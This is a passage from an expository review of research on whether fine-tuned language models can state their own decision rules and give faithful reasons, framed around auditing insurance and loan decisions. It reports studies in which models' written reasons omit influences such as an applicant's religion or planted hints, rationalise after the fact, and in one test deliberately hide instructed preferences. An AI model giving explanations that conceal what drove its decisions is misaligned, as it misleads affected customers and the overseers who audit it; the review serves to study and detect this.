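In all these experiments, the researchers chose what each model would learn, so they had the correct description from the start. But an institution doesn't know which habits its model has picked up from old decisions. Fine-tuning can, for example, make a model more or less willing to help with harmful requests even if nobody intended it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied this change in 213 models, fine-tuned for many purposes, that the public had uploaded to Hugging Face. To measure it, the researchers sent each model and its base model 1,523 test requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

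Yoshida and colleagues also changed what the adapter receives as input. At each layer, an ordinary introspection adapter receives the same input x as the rest of the layer and adds its own output, BAx, to the total. Theirs receives the base model's output at that layer, W₀x, and, as a separate input, the amount that fine-tuning added to it, so it can respond to the change directly. For each method, the table averages eight scores, which are the accuracy and F1 on three-way and five-way versions of the question for each of two base models.

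| Test | Always the commonest answer | Probe | Ordinary adapter | Adapter given the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The last row is closest to an institution's position, and there the ordinary adapter was barely better than always giving the most common answer. The new design did better, but a probe, which takes far less compute to train, was competitive throughout. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a paragraph about what changed, and these paragraphs were consistently better than what the fine-tuned models wrote without an adapter.

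### Thresholds, exceptions and weights

A casework rule contains thresholds (30 days), exceptions (unless an agent promised cover) and weights for resolving conflicts between considerations. None of these studies tests whether a tool that reads the difference between two models can recover any of these elements. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models on known numerical weights, but asked the models about those weights directly.

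One of Shenoy and colleagues' training categories is the closest this research comes to a decision rule. Its 98 models each learned to choose by a single factor, such as always buying the cheapest home or always selecting the database that covers the most years. Every problem contained five numbers, and the researchers edited the training answers so that none stated the rule. This was one of the five categories behind the 77.3% figure, so adapters may well be able to report rules of this kind, though rules with one factor and no exceptions are about as simple as rules can be.

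The grading makes even that result hard to interpret. Shenoy and colleagues told the judge to accept "I have issues with response length" as a correct description of a model that writes overlong answers, because it names the right subject, even though it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. By the same standard, "I consider how late the claim is" would count as a correct report of "refuse claims filed after 30 days". A perfect score would therefore not show that the adapter had identified the 30-day limit, or even that late claims fare worse than punctual ones.

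Boëlle and colleagues' other experiments have a similar limit. In the one closest to everyday fine-tuning, they trained adapters to describe models fine-tuned on 987 ordinary language tasks, including classification and translation, and the descriptions scored as high as 4.84 out of 5. But a typical description was "Translate from Gujarati to Marathi", and the equivalent for a claims model would be "decide insurance claims". The descriptions of all the test tasks had also appeared in training, so the adapter had to recognise which task a new model had learned, not explain how the model performed it.

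Diff Interpretation Tuning could be tested on real rules without any new technique. Researchers could invent several hundred benefits like Bench-Capon's, each with its own deadlines, exceptions and weights, and have a program generate a decision record for each. They would fine-tune an adapter on every record, then train a describing adapter to state the rules. They would test the describing adapter on benefits it had not seen, scoring each number and exception separately. Choosing the numbers at random would prevent the describing adapter from scoring well by guessing 30 days. They would also need to check that each fine-tuned model had learned its rule, since Bench-Capon's networks missed two of six conditions. The work would be expensive, but one describing adapter would serve every institution that uses the same base model.

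For now, an analyst can use these tools to find leads. If an introspection adapter reports that the model favours long-standing customers, she can change how long the customer has held a policy in a few dozen files, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's decisions change.

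## Asking the model to state its own rule

An analyst can also ask the fine-tuned model which criteria it applies, without the special adapters described in the previous section. She doesn't need access to the model's parameters, and the answer comes in plain language. To check whether the answer is true, researchers compare the weight the model claims to give each fact with the weight estimated from its choices, a method psychologists have long used on people. The evidence on models comes from planted rules and public benchmarks, not from casework.

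### What people report about their own judgements

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses early studies that Slovic and Lichtenstein had reviewed in 1971. In most of them, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from questionnaire scores, or stockbrokers assessed shares from figures such as the earnings ratio. The experts then stated how much they had relied on each figure, and researchers compared their answers with a formula fitted to their judgements. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that every study that allowed this comparison had found "serious discrepancies".

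Nisbett and Wilson were struck that the two sets of weights agreed at all, since they had found almost no other evidence that people can tell what influences them. They suggested that clinicians and brokers learn during training how much each figure should count, and could recite those weights before seeing a case. They expected admissions officials to be fairly accurate for the same reason. If they are right, an expert's account of her criteria may be little more than the stated rule repeated from memory.

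They therefore proposed a stricter standard: a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, people judged someone's intelligence and reported how much various facts had influenced them. Their reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' actual effects, but guesses by observers who had only a brief description of the facts correlated at 0.98. For three other judgements, such as how much they liked the person, the correlations for people's own reports were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better or worse.

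John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, disputed this pessimism with what was in effect a planted-rule experiment on people. Students guessed the prices of 100 diamonds, each rated from 0 to 10 on four qualities, and saw the correct price after every guess. A program calculated it as follows:

price = 200·cut + 50·colour + 100·clarity + 400·carat + 500 + random error

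The students then stated how important each quality was. Prices calculated from their stated weights were generally close to prices calculated from the true weights. This is a lenient test, because the carat rating alone had a correlation of 0.84 with the true price. The stated weights predicted the students' own guesses less well. In the first experiment, with nine students, formulas fitted to their last 50 guesses had a median correlation of 0.80 with those guesses, compared with 0.70 for formulas using their stated weights. Three students stated weights that did not match how they were pricing the diamonds.

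More recent evidence is more favourable to people's self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, described by nine attributes. The average correlation between the weights a participant stated and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy, reached about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants therefore described their own weights more accurately than outsiders did, which was the test Nisbett and Wilson had set.

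Participants were less accurate about how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported their method, such as weighing everything or following a single attribute, when guessing would have been right one time in six. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, but only 40% of these participants did, so some of those studies probably marked accurate reports as wrong. The participants were also choosing by personal taste, whereas a claims handler has a manual and, when asked for her criteria, may recite it instead of describing how she decides.

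### Models that name a tendency

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a tendency without describing it. One model was trained on examples of always choosing the riskier option. When asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on models with freely available weights, using the smallest possible adapter (rank 1 on a single layer). The model trained on risky choices described itself correctly in all of its answers, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. Two models trained to trick another player into saying a secret word described themselves correctly in 66% and 56% of answers.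 Much larger adapters did about as well on the first two tasks and somewhat better on the third.

The researchers could get similar results by replacing the adapter with one fixed list of numbers, added to the activations for every input. This suits a tendency that applies everywhere, such as a taste for risk. But an insurer's rule has to favour payment for some files and refusal for others, and these experiments don't show that a model can state the conditions that separate them. Many of the questions also named the quality at issue, for example by asking whether the model wrote secure or insecure code, which an analyst can't do if she doesn't know what her model has learned.

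It is also unclear how the models produce these answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that they must draw on privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow for the simpler possibility that training a model to make risky choices may also make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking, without it basing that description on how it chooses. The answer would then be true, but later training could change the choices without changing the answer.

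### A hundred characters with planted weights

Plunkett and colleagues went on to test whether models can report exact numbers. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. The options in each case differed on the same five attributes, and each character had five random weights ω between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher score:

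U(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The training data showed which option the character preferred but not the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense could not predict them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

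To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression to the answers, as RLIE did with its rules. The inputs were the differences between options A and B on each attribute, measured on the same scale. The regression found the weights that made the model's choices most probable. If the model tends to pick the flat with the lower ceiling when the other attributes are similar, the weight on ceiling height is negative.

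The researchers then gave the models more choices of the same kind, but told them to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, instead of giving a decision. The researchers asked ten times per character, each time in a new session so that the model couldn't look back at its choices, and averaged the answers.

The invented numbers below show a possible result for one character. The fitted weights are rescaled for comparison, and the last two columns describe two flats.

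| Attribute | Planted weight | Fitted weight | Reported weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | −50 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Natural light | 30 | 70 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Quiet | −20 | 10 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Walkability | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the planted weights, flat A scores 72 − 48 + 15 − 8 + 10 = 41 and flat B scores 62, so Macbeth takes B. The fitted weights also favour B, by 24 points. The reported weights favour A by 2 points, so someone who followed the model's own account would choose the other flat. The report is right or nearly right about three attributes, but it greatly overstates the importance of quiet and has ceiling height the wrong way round. The fitted weights have a correlation of 0.84 with the planted ones, and the reported weights have one of 0.54 with the fitted ones. These are also the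 figures for GPT-4o over all 500 weights:

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights with planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reports with the same fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported with fitted, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is a control for the possibility that a fine-tuned model might keep some ordinary preferences, such as one for high ceilings, and report them correctly by common sense. If so, the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, would have guessed the weights nearly as well, but they did not. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, because the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Some of the shortfall must come from noise in the fitted weights, since each set was estimated from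 only 50 choices.

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on correct reports of the planted weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The training also helped with 100 new characters with no planted weights, whose choices the models made from general knowledge. The correlation between reported and fitted weights for these new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Part of the gain may come from learning to use the scale, because the instruction didn't explain that a negative number means the character dislikes an attribute.

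An insurer can't train its model on correct reports of its own criteria, because it doesn't yet know them. But it could invent some offices with known weights, add their decisions to the training data, train the model to report those weights, and then ask it about the real office. The result for the held-back characters suggests this might work, at least if the invented cases closely resemble the real ones.

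### Models that decide well and report badly

In October 2026 Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models to examine what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. They trained adapters on 100 characters' choices and never on reports. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between fitted and planted weights. Only the largest showed signs of reporting what it had learned. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had clearly negative correlations between their reports and their choices, so following their reports would be worse than ignoring them. The researchers can't fully explain the negative correlations.

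Further training made a large difference to the biggest model:

| Training steps | Fitted with planted weights | Reported with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

An institution that stopped training once decisions were good enough could easily end up with the model in the first row, and it could not tell from the decisions that the model's self-reports were unreliable. More training does not reliably fix this, though. In some 31-billion-weight versions of Gemma 4, another family of models, self-reports became accurate as decisions improved, but in the others they stayed poor.

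Atkinson and colleagues then looked for where in the 32-billion-parameter model the adapter stored the characters' preferences. They removed the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers and recorded when the choices and reports stopped matching the planted weights. This happened five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. Each layer can use information only from earlier layers. The researchers suspect that the base model already has a mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that a preference stored too late can affect the choice but can't be used by that mechanism.

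They tested this idea on the model with 14 billion weights, which has 40 layers and had learned to choose well but not to report. When they trained an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became much more accurate. The improvement might have come from the adapter being smaller, so they also trained adapters on only the later layers. None of those produced accurate reports, and some produced negative correlations. An insurer that trains its own adapter could therefore try restricting it to the earlier layers, which would take little extra work. However, nobody has tested this on anything like an insurance claim.

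### Comparing what drives decisions and reports

A report may match a model's choices without being based on whatever produces them. Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign of a shared basis that doesn't depend on reading the report. For each of many new characters, they added a small adapter to each of the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model in the table above. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both made good choices but only one reported accurately.

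For each adapter, they measured how much every part contributes to deciding and, separately, to reporting. They turned up the adapter's effect in small steps from nothing to full strength, and calculated how much of the resulting change in the model's output came from each part. This gives two lists of scores, u for deciding and v for reporting, which they compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u·v) / (‖u‖·‖v‖)

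If an adapter had only three parts, with scores of (4, 1, 0) for deciding and (3, 2, 0) for reporting, the similarity would be 14 / (√17·√13) = 0.94. If the reporting scores were (0, 1, 4) instead, it would be 1/17, or 0.06, because deciding and reporting would depend mostly on different parts.

The real averages were 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the parts that mattered most for reporting were also in layer 38, but those for deciding were in layer 49, which fits the idea that the preferences were stored too late. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate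 ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The test is much weaker when an insurer has only one model to judge. The scores of the two groups overlap, so a low similarity isn't strong evidence that a particular model's self-reports are inaccurate. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within a single model, similarity correlated with the accuracy of the reports at only about 0.2. For now, the method is more useful for explaining why some self-reports are accurate than for checking whether a particular one is.

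### What any model could have said

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied the outsider test from the 1970s to 12 language models, including three leading ones with and without written reasoning. None had been trained on a planted rule. The researchers used nine public evaluations of behaviour. One measures, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured rates.

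| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models' answers about themselves reflected some knowledge of how AI systems behave in general, but nothing detectable beyond that. Larger models did no better.

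This is consistent with the results for planted weights. Random weights are impossible to guess, so an accurate report of them must come from the fine-tuning. But if a claims model's stated rule covers lateness, missing documents and signs of fraud, it may describe insurers in general, because most of an insurer's criteria are easy to guess. The analyst should ask the base model the same question and consider only what the fine-tuned model adds.

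Blandfort and Pawar also found that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by an average of 15 percentage points. A claims model's statement that it ignores surnames would therefore be very weak evidence that it does. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the fine-tuning. An analyst who trains a model to report its criteria should measure its decisions again afterwards, or keep the original model for making decisions and train a copy to report the criteria.

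### Learning from experiments on the model

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this second arrangement, in which a copy of a fixed model is trained to explain the original. The researchers got the correct answers for training by experimenting on the fixed model, so they didn't need to know its rule. In the experiment closest to casework, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and checked whether removing it changed the fixed model's answer. The copy learned to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

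A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was completely right about Qwen3-8B 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another model family, reached 58.1% after the same training, and Qwen3-8B without training reached 8.9%. When the researchers changed the model's activations instead of its input, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%, respectively.

These results suggest that a model is well suited to explaining itself, but a closely related model may do just as well. On a third task, describing what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, a difference that could be due to chance. A version nearly nine times larger scored lower than both. Li and colleagues think performance depends on how similar the explaining model's activations are to those of the model it explains.

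An insurer could produce the same kind of training data by deleting documents or sentences from old files and recording how the model's decision changes. The trained copy would then predict which parts of a new file matter, but only one file at a time, so somebody would still have to work out the general rule from its answers. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, such explanations always need to be checked with more rigorous methods.

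### Conditions, exceptions and facts nobody has named

The rules in the experiments with characters are much simpler than those in most manuals. Each is a weighted sum, so a given increase in an attribute always changes the result by the same amount and in the same direction. The rule for the welfare benefit from earlier sections can't be written this way because it has a distance condition and a strict age limit. Nobody has shown that a model trained on decisions about such a benefit can report the age limit or the exception for out-patients.

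The scoring would also have to change. If a model applied a condition or an exception, a regression would still return five weights, and they might predict its choices fairly well, just as a sum predicted the choices of Rorer's programmed judge even though the judge multiplied. A model that correctly reported the exception would get a poor score for disagreeing with the regression. Researchers would have to test the reported rule on cases where it and the regression predict different choices. They could use the invented benefits from the previous section, and asking each model a direct question takes almost no effort.

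A more basic limitation is that the instruction to report listed the five attributes, so the model only had to supply numbers. An analyst who can list the relevant facts can get those numbers more reliably from a regression on the model's choices. Asking the model is most useful when the analyst can't list the facts, as is usually the case with letters and emails.

She can therefore use the model's answers to identify candidate features and its decisions to estimate their weights. She would ask the model many times, in separate sessions, what distinguishes the claims it pays from those it refuses, and set aside anything the base model also mentions. If the fine-tuned model keeps bringing up, say, whether the customer telephoned before writing, she can have someone record that fact for a few hundred files and include it in a regression or a tree fitted to the model's decisions. This takes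 some clerical time, but if the fact makes a difference, the self-report has supplied a feature that she had not thought of and that the manual does not mention.

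## Reasons given for individual decisions

An insurer that refuses a claim usually has to tell the customer why, and a fine-tuned model can write the reason along with the decision. This reason concerns a single file, whereas the self-reports in the previous section concerned a model's criteria in general. It is therefore easier to test, because an analyst can alter the file and run the model again. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks and invented applications, but one study uses real mortgage decisions.

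Some laws require the reason to be the true one. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific, principal reasons, either in its notice or on request. Under the official commentary, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, but not car insurance claims. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus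 on AI has been published*. Article 86 is outside those sections, but they contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so people probably can't rely on the right before then.

### Where a written reason comes from

If an institution trains a model on verdicts alone, nothing in the training connects the model's decisions with the reasons it gives. The model learns when to refuse from past verdicts, but its ability to write a refusal letter comes from the base model. It might refuse an insurance claim because its file contains few documents, but write that the damage predates the policy, a common reason for refusal.

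Training on officials' written reasons helps only if those reasons were true. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment in which 32 US federal judges each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the judgment differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A model trained to imitate such a record accurately could learn to base its decisions on the defendant's characteristics and still write about the precedent.

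Researchers can check whether a model's verdicts and reasons are at least connected. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested models trained to produce both. They checked whether disturbing the input affected verdicts and reasons to a similar degree, and whether both depended on the same parts of the input. The best models of the time did well, but the researchers consider such a connection necessary, not sufficient, for the reasons to be faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

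Fine-tuning may weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that after fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B more often kept its answer when researchers paraphrased its reasoning, and interprets this as a decline in faithfulness. The effect on GPT-4 was minimal. The evidence is weak, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and so should not change the answer even if the model relies on its reasoning.

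*Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) and *Vichara* (2026) both describe models that predict and explain Indian court judgments. Both projects scored the explanations by their similarity to reference texts and by expert ratings, which for *Vichara* covered clarity, usefulness and how well the explanation linked the facts to the outcome. A persuasive but invented explanation could score well on all of these measures, so even expert ratings don't establish whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons for its prediction.

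### Changing a fact

The most direct test is to change the fact that the reason cites. If the letter refuses a claim because the customer filed it on day 41, the analyst changes the date to day 10. If the model still refuses the claim, either the reason was wrong or the claim also fails for some other reason. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends this idea to many cases. It defines faithfulness as how closely a concept's effect on the model's answers matches how often the model's explanations mention it. By this definition, explanations can be unfaithful because they cite facts that don't affect the answers or omit facts that do.

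Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for omissions:

1. A language model reads about 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides both versions. If the attribute has no effect, decisions should change about equally often in each direction.
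4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of it cites the attribute as a ground for the decision, the program discards the attribute, because the model is open about using it.

The researchers tested seven general models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using invented applications for loans and admissions. In one loan case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model rejected one version, describing the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two other models favoured formally written loan applications by three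 to four points, again mostly without citing the style. An institution's staff could easily have a similar unwritten habit.

To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes and to hide this in its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. But it can find only attributes that the first model suggests, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended attribute. A quality check for this problem removed 42% of the candidates.

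### Planting an influence

Researchers can also add a cue that could influence the answer to the prompt, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using cues such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their written reasoning.

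Newer reasoning models write a long passage of thinking before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 reasoning models with freely available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times, and had another model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The type of hint also mattered:

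| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first two hints resemble material in case files, such as an earlier decision or a senior colleague's opinion, and the models acknowledged them least.

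The percentages depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same responses differently gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. An insurer would learn more by planting a colleague's opinion in some of its own files than from these percentages.

A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A customer normally sees only the final answer, so the insurer should keep the thinking on file.

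*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. A short explanation has to leave things out, and an incomplete reason isn't necessarily false. But if the omitted influence decided the case, a customer who relies on the explanation to appeal will dispute the wrong thing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, on ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

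### Predicting other decisions from the reason

A true reason should help a reader predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. A predictor sees a case, the model's answer and a similar case, and predicts the model's answer to the second case. It does this once without the model's explanation and once with it:

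gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The explanation has removed 30% of the predictor's errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two facts. An insurer could find similar pairs in its own files. Five language models acted as predictors, and the gains from the explanations ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations were informative for every model tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) made a similar comparison with both human readers and language models, and its results were also positive, according to Mayne and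 colleagues.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came from what any capable model could have written about the same answer, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' predictions about themselves mostly reflect general knowledge.

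Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so a rule based on that principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

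Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Their system found thousands of such effects by editing prompts, at about $1–2 per behaviour investigated.

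They then gave a predictor access to tools that read the model's activations, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped it predict which edits to a case would change the model's behaviour. Training a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour worked, even on kinds of cases it hadn't seen, but training it to write explanations had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can run the edited case. An institution has its model, so it should trust a rerun over an explanation when the two disagree.

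### LAMP

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, test whether the factors a model cites account for its behaviour on similar inputs. Their method needs only the model's answers:

1. Ask the model ten times for the probability of a verdict and for five factors, each with an importance weight. Have the model condense the resulting 50 factors into five, and ask for new weights w for these.
2. Change each weight slightly at random: w̃ᵢ = wᵢ(1 + εᵢ), where εᵢ lies between −δ and δ.
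3. Give the model the same text with the five factors and their changed weights, and record the new probability p.
4. Repeat this many times, and fit the formula p ≈ β₁w̃₁ + … + β₅w̃₅.

Each coefficient β shows how strongly the probability responds to a stated weight. If β for "missing receipt" is −0.5, raising that weight by 0.1 lowers the probability of payment by about five percentage points. The formula describes the model only near its original answer, so the size of the changes matters. The expected error is

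error(δ) = ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

H measures how curved the model's response is, σ² is the random variation in its answers, n is the number of queries and d is the number of factors. The first term grows with δ because a straight line fits a curve badly over a wide range. The second term shrinks as δ grows because random variation hides the effect of very small changes. The total is lowest at δ* = (9dσ²/(n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d)), and LAMP discards changes larger than δ*.

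The developers tried LAMP on four commercial models and three public datasets of film reviews, seemingly harmful prompts and hate speech. The formulas explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The low figures come partly from cases where the model was almost certain and its probability hardly changed.

Changing a weight in a prompt is artificial, so the developers also had a language model rewrite the texts to emphasise some factors and play down others. On film reviews, the formula's average squared error in predicting the new probabilities was between 0.009 and 0.043, depending on the model. Always predicting 50% gave errors between 0.116 and 0.228. A squared error of 0.03 still means predictions are typically off by about 17 percentage points.

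For 13 published medical cases, three gastroenterologists judged whether each factor pushed the diagnosis in the direction they expected. They agreed with LAMP's coefficients 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, and with one another 63.5% of the time. Their agreement with the coefficients shows how plausible the factors are to an expert, but not whether they drove the diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues say they don't judge whether the cited factors are faithful, and their design wouldn't allow them to. Step 3 tells the model how much each factor should count, so a change in its answer may only show that it follows instructions. The formula also leaves out any factor the model never cites. If a claims model refused some customers because of their surnames but cited missing receipts, LAMP could still find that its answers responded consistently to the weight on receipts. A negative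 result would be more useful to an insurer, because the letter shouldn't present a factor as important if the probability doesn't respond to its stated weight at all.

### LEXMA

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a model to explain its decisions to both loan officers and applicants. Their method, LEXMA, used real decisions that American lenders made on mortgage applications in 2024, taken from a public federal dataset. The model, Qwen3-4B, first reasons, then writes an explanation and finally gives its decision. Training had three stages:

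1. **Imitation.** GPT-5 wrote an explanation and a decision for each of 30,000 applications, and Qwen learned to reproduce them. If GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, the researchers asked it to find its mistake and write a new response.
2. **Correct decisions.** Qwen produced several complete responses to each of 15,000 applications. The program strengthened the responses whose decision matched the lender's and weakened the others, storing the changes in an adapter.
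3. **Tone.** A second adapter learned from 1,000 applications to write politely and at or below an eighth-grade reading level. It is active only when the model writes to applicants.

None of the explanations in the first stage came from the lenders. When GPT-5 had to correct itself, it already knew the decision it was explaining. *Recon* (2026) calls this rationalisation, as opposed to the reasoning that produces a decision. The federal dataset contains codes for lenders' own reasons for denial, but Cheng and colleagues don't report comparing the explanations with them.

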